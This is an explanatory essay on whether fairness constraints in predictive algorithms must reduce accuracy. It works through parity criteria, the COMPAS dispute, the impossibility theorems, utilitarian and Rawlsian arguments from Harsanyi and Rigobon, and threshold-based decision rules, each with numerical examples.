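# Is the conflict between fairness and accuracy inherent, or does it depend on the ethical framework?

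## What accuracy, welfare and fairness each measure

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how predictive models treat different people and groups, and how designers can make that treatment fair. These models inform decisions about bail, loans, hiring, college admissions and medical care. Much of the research assumes that a designer who wants a fairer model must accept a less accurate one. Critics argue that this tradeoff arises only under particular assumptions. In their view, if a designer counts every person's loss equally and minimises the total, the most accurate model is the best one, and counting people equally may already be a way of being fair to them. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney, 2025) describes a continuing debate over whether the tradeoff is inherent or contingent.

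A conflict between fairness and accuracy can come from how we define a good outcome, how we define fairness, or what information the model has. Missing information requires better data rather than new definitions, but better data will not reconcile definitions that are incompatible.

### Labels, losses and scores

A predictive model uses facts about a person, called features, to predict an outcome. Designers fit the model to past cases, each with a recorded outcome called the label. For a loan model, the features might include income and payment history, and the label might be whether the borrower repaid.

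The label a model is trained to predict may not match the outcome that matters. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, describe American lenders who turned down qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. A model trained on those records would keep classifying creditworthy people as defaulters, and it would look accurate when tested against the same records.

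Loss measures how wrong or harmful the model's output is for one person. In the simplest case it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate, and accuracy is the share of correct predictions. The average loss within one group is the group error. A designer can also assign a higher loss to one kind of mistake than to another. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) allow for this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* with a loss that depends on both the prediction and the correct label.

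A false positive is a person for whom the model predicts an outcome that does not happen. A false negative is a person for whom the model fails to predict an outcome that does happen. The outcome can be good or bad. In criminal justice it is usually a new arrest and in lending it is often repayment, so a false positive hurts a defendant but favours a loan applicant. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome for whom the model wrongly predicts it. Among people with the outcome, the true positive rate is the share the model identifies, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome.

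Many models return a risk score, such as a probability of 0.7, and the decision-maker acts on everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold generally means fewer false positives and more false negatives. Judging the scores themselves requires a different kind of loss. The Brier score, one of Kinney's examples, adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probability and the result for each possible outcome, so an 80% forecast has a loss of 0.08 if the event occurs and 1.28 if it does not. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best on average only by reporting the true probability. There are infinitely many such rules, and which of two models is more accurate can depend on the rule used.

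Welfare is how well people fare under the decisions that follow from a model's predictions. The decision-maker uses the model, and the decision subject is the person the decision is about. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers tools that predict reoffending. Some American states let judges use them in sentencing, where a high score can bring a harsher penalty. The federal courts use one, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to guide efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may bring a benefit. A false positive means a needless penalty if high scores lead to punishment, and perhaps some unneeded help if they lead to support. The same model, with the same accuracy, could therefore affect people's welfare very differently under the two policies.

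### Three criteria for groups

Kinney cites a catalogue of eighteen fairness metrics covering thirty-nine notions of fairness. Most of the metrics in common use are parity constraints, which require some statistic to be equal across groups. Three come up often.

Statistical parity means equal selection rates, so if the bank approves 40% of one group, it must approve 40% of the other. The criterion is practical because it doesn't use the label, and Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, observe that many legal and professional frameworks rely on it for that reason. But Hardt and colleagues object that, because the criterion ignores the label, a bank could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. This can happen without ill will when the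 bank has little data on one group.

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Among people who would repay, each group has the same chance of getting a loan, and the same holds among people who would default. Checking this requires a trustworthy label for whether each person would repay.

Calibration means that a given score stands for the same probability in every group. For example, in each group, about 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that without calibration, a decision-maker would have an incentive to treat people with identical scores differently depending on their group. Predictive parity, the counterpart for yes-or-no predictions, requires that the positive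 predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, be equal across groups.

### The perfect classifier

Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in A and 20 in B have the outcome being predicted. A classifier (a model that answers yes or no) that makes no mistakes selects exactly those people. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. However, it selects 50% of A and 20% of B, which violates statistical parity by 30 percentage points.

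Restoring statistical parity means selecting the same share of each group, which the designer can do only by misclassifying some people.

| Rule | Selected in A | Selected in B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Equal selection at 20% | 20 | 20 | 30 false negatives | 0 | 85% |
| Equal selection at 35% | 35 | 35 | 15 false negatives | 15 false positives | 85% |
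| Equal selection at 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 false positives | 85% |

The best available rule makes 30 errors among 200 people at any common rate between 20% and 50%, and more outside that range. Within the range, the choice of rate affects who bears the errors but not how many there are.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the general result that, under statistical parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. If a group's selection rate differs from its base rate by some number of points, at least that percentage of predictions in the group are wrong. Both groups have the same selection rate under parity, so its distances from the two base rates sum to at least the gap between them. This bound holds for every possible model, and it means that at least one group has an error rate of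 at least half the gap. Overall accuracy, unlike the sum of the group error rates, also depends on group size. With 900 people in A and 100 in B, selecting half of everyone gives 30 errors in 1,000, or 97% accuracy, and all 30 errors are in group B.

The rules that equalise selection also break equalized odds, which the perfect classifier had satisfied. At 35%, the true positive rate is 70% in A and 100% in B. A line of algebra shows why the two criteria pull apart. A group's selection rate is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the remaining share times the false positive rate. If both error rates are equal across groups, then

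gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The left side is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier selects people with the outcome no more often than people without it, which makes it no better than random selection. Bargh and colleagues reach the same result graphically and illustrate it with a hypothetical bank that screens 8,000 mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, as do a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. One classifier selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group. It satisfies both criteria but is useless, because by their counts 59% of its predictions are right, while rejecting every applicant would be right 72.5% of the time.

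In the 200-person example, the information is complete and the label is correct by stipulation. The conflict with accuracy therefore comes entirely from the definition of fairness, and it disappears when equalized odds replaces statistical parity. Hardt and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer equalized odds, arguing that a predictor that reproduces the actual outcome can hardly count as discriminatory. Their argument is persuasive where the label is trustworthy, but less so where a base rate of 20% reflects past exclusion or mistaken records of the kind Cooper and Abrams describe. The setting also matters. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity suits employment and admissions, where law may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify in predicting reoffending. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) warn in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* that, under statistical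 parity, a court might have to jail women who pose no danger so that men and women go free at the same rate.

### The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility results

These criteria became famous through a dispute that began in May 2016 over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the investigative news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years, and counted every medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against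 black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending regardless of race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) checked this on about 5,000 of the same defendants in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* and found it roughly true. Among defendants who scored seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended. They also warned that the data recorded rearrests, which heavier policing of black neighbourhoods could inflate. ProPublica's own tables imply that overall accuracy was also similar, at about 64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants. The two sides agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about which ones measure fairness.

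Chouldechova showed that the two complaints could not both have been met. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then in any group

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. It relates false positives as a share of the people without the outcome to false positives as a share of the people whom the tool flags. Once a group's PPV, false negative rate and outcome rate are fixed, so is its false positive rate. Suppose a tool had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the false positive rates would have to be 45% and 28% respectively.

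Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores, using three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score, x, in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it receive the same average score, y, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = px + (1 − p)y. If x is 1 and y is 0, prediction is perfect and the equation holds for every p. For any other x and y, only one value of p satisfies the equation, so the groups must have equal base rates. No scoring method can meet all three conditions outside those two cases, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

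A perfect predictor satisfies every condition that Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova set out. Accuracy is therefore closer to a way of resolving the conflict between those conditions, and is not itself one of them.

### Four claims about a tradeoff

The idea that fairness reduces accuracy is older than the COMPAS dispute. Zhao and Gordon quote an earlier paper's claim that "accuracy must be traded-off for lowering the dependency" between predictions and group membership. After 2016 the idea took a standard mathematical form. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues maximised public safety, net of the cost of detention, subject to a fairness constraint. They found that the best rule under the constraint generally differs from the best rule without it, and concluded that fairness reduces this net benefit. Berk and colleagues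 wrote in the same year that, except in trivial cases, nobody can maximise accuracy and fairness together.

Cooper and Abrams object to treating accuracy as the objective and fairness as the constraint, because fairness can then appear only as a loss of accuracy and becomes the thing researchers have to defend. They point out that one could equally describe accuracy as a loss of fairness, though few people do. They also cite the public-safety objective as an example of accuracy in conflict with fairness. Strictly, that objective measures welfare, and it adds to the confusion because it is easily mistaken for accuracy.

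At least four different claims travel under the name of the tradeoff. One is a truism about optimisation, which Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, states formally. Let H be the set of models a designer could choose and H_C the subset that satisfies some constraint. Then

lowest loss in H_C ≥ lowest loss in H,

because every model in H_C was already available in H. This holds for any constraint whatever, including ones that have nothing to do with fairness. And the sign allows equality. In the 200-person example, equalized odds costs nothing, because the most accurate classifier already satisfies it. Fazelpour adds that a designer often has many models which predict about equally well and differ a good deal in their treatment of groups, so it would be a mistake to assume in advance that a constraint carries any cost at all.

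The impossibility results concern conflicts between fairness criteria, so they do not prove that fairness reduces accuracy. ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing over the same predictions, and therefore the same level of accuracy, but each could cite a fairness criterion that supported its side.

Sometimes the trade-off is between one group's accuracy and another's. For example, the test score that best separates repayers from defaulters might be 60 in group A and 50 in group B. A lender who has to use a single cut-off can move it towards 50 and make fewer mistakes about B but more about A. Maximising overall accuracy then favours the larger group. The conflict disappears if the lender can use a separate cut-off for each group, so it came from a limit on the information the rule could use. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessment, describes a harsher case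 in which nothing can raise accuracy for the worse-off group, so the only way to equalise error is to lower accuracy for the better-off group. Philosophers call this levelling down, since it narrows the gap without helping anyone.

The remaining claim, that making a working model fairer worsens its predictions, is empirical, and the evidence is mixed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that the loss of public safety in Broward County could be large. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) reports experiments with a simple classifier that has an adjustable weight on fairness, and proposes a law that fairness times accuracy is constant for each dataset. The experiments do not fully support this law, because a high weight on fairness lowered overall accuracy only "sometimes", whereas the law implies that every gain in fairness lowers it. *Tradeoffs are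 Domain Dependent* cites projects that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. These projects do not contradict the truism, because the inequality compares models within one fixed set, judged against one fixed label, and gathering new data or repairing the label changes what is being compared.

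## The argument that weighting everyone equally is already fair

Researchers who write about the tradeoff usually treat accuracy as a technical goal and fairness as an ethical one. Daniel Rigobon (2023) challenges that division in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*. He points out that a utilitarian designer, who judges outcomes by the total welfare of everyone affected, might choose the most accurate model for purely ethical reasons.

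### Rigobon's dilemma

Rigobon thinks of a model as distributing loss across a population. Some people end up with a small loss and others with a large one, and an ethical theory can tell the designer which distribution is best. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Each person's disutility, meaning the harm they suffer, is the model's loss on them.
2. The same loss function applies to everyone.
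3. The best model is the one with the smallest sum of disutilities.
4. Fairness asks the designer to count everyone equally.

It follows that the most accurate model is also the fair one. If harm is the same thing as loss, the utilitarian designer minimises

total loss = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ,

where ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first person, and so on for all n people. Dividing by n gives the average loss, so in a fixed population the model with the smallest total also has the smallest average, which makes it the most accurate. Each person's loss appears in the sum once, with the same weight as anyone else's. The designer has therefore counted everyone equally.

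Rigobon asks whether weighting everyone equally could already count as fair, and argues that anyone who asserts a tradeoff between fairness and accuracy must hold either that people's utility does not depend on accuracy in the way assumed or that the utilitarian approach is unfair. Rigobon neither asserts the tradeoff nor endorses utilitarianism. The paper criticises utilitarians for being willing to accept a large increase in inequality for a tiny gain in the average, and Rawlsians for having little concern for the majority. Rigobon prefers to describe the conflict as one between two ideas of the good, total utility and the position of the worst-off, and constructs a family of objectives that lie between them.

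Both options in the dilemma are broad. Someone who denies the link between utility and accuracy might think that the label is wrong, that a correct prediction can hurt the person it is about, or that the same mistake hurts some people more than others. Rigobon allows the loss to be any measure of harm, provided that the same measure applies to everyone. But if the designer measures harm by something other than prediction error, the model with the lowest total harm need not be the most accurate.

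Anyone who defines fairness as a parity constraint has already taken the other option, at least in part. They think a model can weight everyone equally and still be unfair because its results differ too much between groups. The dilemma does not refute them, but it means they are defending an ethical position and cannot present the tradeoff as a purely mathematical fact.

Which model is most accurate depends on the loss function, and choosing one is an ethical decision. Suppose two models predict how many hours of home care each of two patients needs. Model A is exactly right about one patient and three hours out for the other, while Model B is two hours out for both. If harm is proportional to the size of the error, A is better, with a total of 3 against 4. If harm grows with the square of the error, which is the measure in Rigobon's own example, B is better, with a total of 8 against 9.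 Both measures weight the patients equally, but choosing between them requires deciding whether one large mistake is worse than two moderate ones.

### Bentham, Mill and Harsanyi on equal weights

The idea that everyone should count equally goes back to the early utilitarians. John Stuart Mill attributes the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one" to Jeremy Bentham. Mill thought the greatest happiness principle would be meaningless unless one person's happiness counted for exactly as much as the same amount of another's.

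The philosopher Herbert Spencer objected that utilitarianism must rest on a prior principle, that everybody has an equal right to happiness. Mill replied that it requires only that equal amounts of happiness be equally desirable, whoever feels them. On this view, ten units of happiness for one person are as good as one unit for each of ten people. Mill did think that everyone has an equal claim to the means of happiness, but he held that the general interest limits that claim.

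Bentham's dictum does not explain why a designer should add up people's losses. A Rawlsian designer, who considers only the worst-off person, is also impartial, because it makes no difference who that person is. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham and Mill offered almost no argument for summing in particular. The economist John Harsanyi later gave two arguments for it.

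Both use expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and ranks risky prospects by their average utility, weighted by probability. The theory rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
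- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Harsanyi's earlier argument, the impartial observer, appeared in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). Imagine someone who has to choose between two societies without knowing who they will be in either, and who has an equal chance of being each person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out what the argument assumes. The observer follows expected utility theory. When the observer imagines being Ann, they take on Ann's tastes and other traits, and rank prospects by how good they are for Ann. And one prospect is morally better than another exactly when such an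 observer would prefer it. With n people, the observer has a 1/n chance of receiving each person's utility, so the expected utility is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

The observer therefore prefers the society with the highest average utility, which is also the one with the highest total if the population is fixed. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment in which people instead judge each society by its worst position. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) replied that anyone who followed this rule in daily life could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

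The other argument, the aggregation theorem, comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) and does not use the observer. Greaves's version has three assumptions. The first two are that the ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and that each individual's ranking, by how good the prospects are for that person, does too. The third is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this third assumption the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the risks will turn out.

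Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example about fruit, which works equally well with loans. Suppose Ann and Bob each want a loan and care only about their own. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get a loan or neither does. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the only loan. Ann has a 50% chance of a loan in either lottery, and so does Bob. Neither of them has a reason to prefer one lottery, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good overall. If V is the overall value of an outcome, expected utility theory then gives

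½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bob only).

We can set V(neither) to zero, because the starting point of a utility scale is arbitrary. The equation becomes V(both) = V(Ann only) + V(Bob only). When only Ann's outcome varies, the overall ranking has to agree with Ann's ranking, so V(Ann only) is Ann's utility multiplied by some positive weight. The same holds for Bob.

The theorem leaves those weights open. A society that counted Ann's utility three times as heavily as Bob's would satisfy all three assumptions. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. With unequal weights, swapping Ann's and Bob's levels of well-being could make the outcome better or worse, which this principle rules out.

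Both of Harsanyi's arguments need an assumption about equality to reach equal weights. The first assumes that the observer has an equal chance of being anyone, and the second needs a separate principle. Harsanyi's contribution is a reason to add up people's utilities, given that everyone counts equally. The result is utilitarian only if those utilities, which come from rankings of risky prospects, measure well-being. The economist Amartya Sen, among others, disputes that they do.

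Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also explains that adding up different people's utilities requires comparing the size of one person's gain with another's. A designer who gives every mistake a loss of 1 has already made that comparison, by assuming that a mistake does the same harm to everyone. Karni and Weymark (2024) give an axiomatic basis for a similar convention, relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before summing. This treats people alike in one sense, but under such a rule, a wrongly refused loan would count the same for an applicant with ample savings as for one about to lose their home.

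### Impartial weighting and equal results

"Fair" can mean that the designer gives everyone's interests the same weight, or that people or groups end up with similar results. Rigobon's argument depends on the first meaning, but most parity constraints and most of the research on the tradeoff use the second.

Weighting everyone equally does very little to secure equal results. In a population of 900 red people and 100 blue people, one model might misclassify 100 red people and nobody else, giving error rates of about 11% for red and zero for blue. Another might misclassify every blue person and no red people, giving error rates of zero for red and 100% for blue. Each model makes 100 mistakes, so a utilitarian designer who weights everyone equally and assigns a loss of 1 to each mistake would be indifferent between them. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, make the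 general point that summing makes two states of the world equivalent if their totals match, however unequal one of them is.

Harsanyi called the philosophical assumptions of the aggregation theorem "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994), but the Pareto principle looks less trivial to someone who cares about equal results. In the first of the two loan lotteries, Ann and Bob always end up in the same position. In the second, exactly one of them gets a loan. An egalitarian could reasonably prefer the first, but the proof requires ranking the two equally. Greaves acknowledges that people who value equality of well-being in itself have a principled reason to reject this form of the Pareto principle.

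The argument is therefore sound only if its premises are true and "fair" means impartial weighting throughout. It then shows that the designer of the most accurate model has favoured nobody. Making the results more equal could still lower accuracy, so both sides of the debate could be right about the same model. To show that no tradeoff exists, a defender of the argument would also have to show that fairness requires only impartial weighting.

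### Counting people or counting groups

The two meanings can lead to different choices of model even when everyone agrees on the label and the harm of a mistake. Suppose a designer must choose between two models for the same 900 red and 100 blue people, and each mistake again has a loss of 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 900 red people | 90 (10%) | 117 (13%) |
| Errors among 100 blue people | 30 (30%) | 13 (13%) |
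| Total errors | 120 | 130 |
| Average of the two group errors | 20% | 13% |
| Higher group error | 30% | 13% |
| Gap between group errors | 20 points | 0 points |

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe three kinds of designer who would judge these figures by different criteria. The utilitarian designer minimises the error in the whole population and picks Model 1. The Rawlsian designer minimises the higher of the two group errors and picks Model 2. The egalitarian designer minimises the gap between the two group errors and also picks Model 2. A designer who gave each group equal weight, and so minimised the average of the two group errors, would pick Model 2 as well.

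Harsanyi's observer would pick Model 1. The observer is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 people, so the chance of being misclassified is 12% under Model 1 and 13% under Model 2. The observer would prefer Model 2 only if the chance of being blue were above 15%, and it is 10%.

The Rawlsian designer's choice also depends on whether they look at groups or individuals. Rigobon prefers individuals because that is closer to Rawls's thought experiment, and notes that the group version is Rawlsian between groups but utilitarian within them. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, the worst-off individual has a loss of 1 under either model, so a designer who looked only at that person would have no reason to choose one model over the other. The case for Model 2 therefore depends on treating a group's error rate as morally significant.

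Averaging the two groups' error rates gives the groups equal weight, but each blue person then counts nine times as much as each red person, which violates Bentham's dictum. A much smaller weight would be enough to change the choice here. Model 1 makes 27 fewer mistakes about red people than Model 2 but 17 more about blue people, so Model 2 becomes the better choice once a mistake about a blue person counts about 1.6 times as much as one about a red person.

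Weighting groups equally also makes the answer depend on how the designer draws the groups. If the designer divides the red people into six groups of 150, each with the same error rates as before, the average over all seven groups becomes about 12.9% under Model 1 and 13% under Model 2. The designer therefore switches to Model 1, although neither model's errors have changed. Weighting people equally avoids this problem because the total is the same however the designer divides the population.

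But weighting everyone equally makes the treatment of blue people depend on how many of them there are. If the population were 850 red and 150 blue, with the same error rates, each model would make 130 errors. The utilitarian designer would choose Model 1 if there were fewer blue people and Model 2 if there were more, even though each blue person's risk of a mistake would still be 30% under Model 1 and 13% under Model 2.

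As with the lender who had to use a single cut-off, the larger group has this influence because both groups share one model. The designer is minimising

total errors = 900 × red error + 100 × blue error,

so reducing the red error by one percentage point prevents nine mistakes, while raising the blue error by one point causes only one. If a change to the model lowers one group's error and raises the other's, the designer will accept up to nine extra points of blue error for each point off the red error. Moving from Model 2 to Model 1 adds 17 points to the blue error and takes 3 off the red error, a ratio of less than six to one, so the utilitarian designer makes the move. There is a limit to how far this can go. If Model 1 misclassified more than 40% of blue people, its total would exceed 130 and the designer would reject it.

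Using a separate model for each group would remove this influence, as separate cut-offs did for the lender. Model 1 for red people and Model 2 for blue people together make 90 + 13 = 103 errors, fewer than either model makes alone. The utilitarian designer would choose this combination, and a Rawlsian designer would have no objection, since the higher group error is still 13%. Only a strict egalitarian would insist on Model 2 for everyone, because the combination leaves a gap of three points between the groups. Closing that gap would add 27 mistakes about red people without reducing the number about blue people.

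## One threshold for everyone: the utilitarian rule for yes-or-no decisions

When a model returns only a risk score, the designer has to choose a threshold for acting on it. For an equal-weight utilitarian, the best rule is to act on everyone whose probability of the predicted outcome exceeds a single threshold, whatever their group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues derived this rule for bail decisions.

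### From probabilities to a cut-off

Suppose a clinic has a treatment that helps some patients and does nothing for others. Count the benefit to a patient it helps as 1, and let p be the probability that it will help a given patient. Treating anyone also has a cost, c, in the same units, which might be side effects or money. Treating a patient yields p − c on average, and leaving them untreated yields zero, so

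total utility = sum of (p − c) over everyone treated.

Each patient adds a separate term, so the clinic can maximise the total by treating each patient whose p is greater than c. A patient's group can matter only as evidence about p. In the bail version, p is the chance that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the harm of detention, measured in crimes prevented. Detention harms the defendant and benefits other people.

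The cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives a general formula. If TP, FP, TN and FN are the values of a true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative, then

cut-off = (TN − FP) / [(TN − FP) + (TP − FN)].

The numerator is the harm of acting on someone when it is a mistake, and TP − FN is the gain from acting when it is right. With c = 0.3, a needless treatment is worth −0.3 and a useful one 0.7, so the cut-off is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3. Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, so its cut-off is 0.5. The most accurate rule is therefore guaranteed to be the utilitarian one only when c is 0.5.

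The derivation assumes that c is the same for everyone and that the value of acting on one person does not depend on who else is selected. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the second assumption fails for a university that wants a varied class as well as strong individual students. Long adds that needless detention may violate a person's rights, and it is unclear how to weigh the risk of such a violation against the risk of crime.

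### One threshold in two groups

Suppose c is 0.3 and the clinic has two groups of 100 patients.

| Chance of benefit (p) | Patients in A | Patients in B | Average gain from treating one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 60 | −0.2 |
| 40% | 40 | 30 | +0.1 |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | +0.4 |

The clinic treats everyone with a 40% or 70% chance of benefit, which is 60% of A and 40% of B. Utility is 12 in A and 7 in B, for a total of 19.

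On average, 34 patients in A and 25 in B would benefit from treatment. The clinic treats 30 of the 34 and 19 of the 25, so the true positive rates are 88% and 76%. It also treats 30 of the 66 patients in A who would not benefit and 21 of the 75 in B, so the false positive rates are 45% and 28%. The rule violates both statistical parity and equalized odds, even though the clinic applies the same standard to every patient.

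### What parity constraints do to the threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, whether the constraint is statistical parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule still uses a cut-off within each group, but the cut-offs generally differ between groups. They could coincide, but this is unlikely in practice.

Statistical parity requires the clinic to treat the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, replacing a treated patient with an untreated one from the same group who has a higher p always raises the total, so within each group the clinic should treat the patients with the highest p, which means using a cut-off. If p is distributed differently in the two groups, the cut-offs that select equal shares will usually differ.

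When false positive rates must be equal across groups, the exchange has to leave each group's rate unchanged. Suppose the clinic treats some patients with a 10% chance of benefit while turning away others in the same group with a 40% chance. Withdrawing treatment from two of the first kind removes 1.8 expected false positives, and treating three of the second kind adds 1.8, so the false positive rate stays the same. The clinic now treats one more person with no more needless treatments on average, so one more patient is expected to benefit, and utility rises by 1 − c, or 0.7. The clinic can improve any rule in this way unless the rule already has a cut-off within each group.

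The theorem assumes that probabilities are spread smoothly between 0 and 1. In the example they come in three clumps, so the clinic sometimes needs a lottery to hit an exact rate.

| Rule | Treated in A | Treated in B | True positive rates (A, B) | False positive rates (A, B) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.3 | 60 | 40 | 88%, 76% | 45%, 28% | 19 |
| Best rule with equal treatment rates | 40 | 40 | 65%, 76% | 27%, 28% | 17 |
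| Best rule with equal false positive rates | about 41 | 40 | 66%, 76% | 28%, 28% | about 17.1 |
| Most accurate rule | 20 | 10 | 41%, 28% | 9%, 4% | 12 |

Under the best rule with equal treatment rates, 20 patients in A who have a 40% chance of benefit lose treatment, and about eight of them would have benefited. This saves 20 × 0.3 = 6 in costs but loses 8 in benefits, so total utility falls by 2. Nobody in B gains, so this is levelling down. Raising B's rate to 60% would be worse, with a total utility of 15, because the extra 20 patients have only a 10% chance of benefiting from a treatment that costs 0.3.

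The constraint also treats similar patients differently. A patient with a 40% chance of benefit is certain to get the treatment if they are in B, but has to win a coin toss if they are in A. Among patients who would benefit, those in A are now less likely than those in B to be treated.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that a similar result holds when the number of people to act on is fixed. Suppose the clinic has exactly 100 courses of treatment and must use them all. One threshold again gives 60 to A and 40 to B, while statistical parity requires 50 each. Parity therefore moves ten courses from patients with a 40% chance of benefit to patients with a 10% chance, so three fewer people benefit. Whether the ten new patients in B are better off depends on what c represents. If c is money that the clinic pays, they gain a small chance of benefit at no expense to themselves. If c is the harm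 from side effects, they are worse off on average.

### Why error rates differ under one standard

A threshold determines what happens to marginal cases, meaning people close to the cut-off, while error rates are averages over everyone, including people far above or below it. These averages can differ between groups even when the thresholds are identical, a problem economists call inframarginality. It arises in their tests for discrimination by police and lenders. Researchers usually cannot see the thresholds that an officer applies to black and white drivers, so they have to infer them from averages. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that this difficulty need not arise with an algorithm, because anyone with access to it can look at the thresholds directly.

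A single threshold can produce unequal error rates even when base rates are equal. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then assigning people to two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads whenever the labelled chance is above 50%. Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land in line with their labels, half the people in each room get heads. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the chances there are closer to 50%, which makes the coins harder to predict.

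If one threshold is the ideal, does a more accurate model come closer to it? Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, define a classifier's departure from the ideal as the share of people for whom its decision differs from that of the single-threshold rule. They prove that

error rate − δ ≤ departure ≤ error rate + δ,

where δ is the average gap between each person's true probability and the threshold rule's decision, written as 0 or 1. This δ equals the threshold rule's own expected error rate, which explains why the bound holds. A classifier can match the outcome while disagreeing with the threshold rule, or the reverse, only for people about whom the threshold rule is wrong.

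A lower error rate therefore lowers the maximum share of people for whom a classifier can depart from the ideal, but the margin, δ, can be wide. In three of the simulated datasets, δ was 0.38, 0.33 and 0.10. At 0.38, a classifier with a 40% error rate could depart from the ideal for between 2% and 78% of people. At 0.10, the range for a classifier with a 12% error rate would be 2% to 22%. Checking this also requires people's true probabilities, which are rarely known outside a simulation.

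In the clinic, δ is 0.305, and the more accurate rule departs further from the ideal. The single threshold makes the right decision for 69.5% of patients. The most accurate rule treats only patients with a 70% chance of benefit and is right for 76.5%, but it turns away 70 of the 200 patients whom the clinic should treat, a departure of 35%. This problem could not arise in the simulations because they used a threshold of 0.5, where the single-threshold rule is the most accurate one possible.

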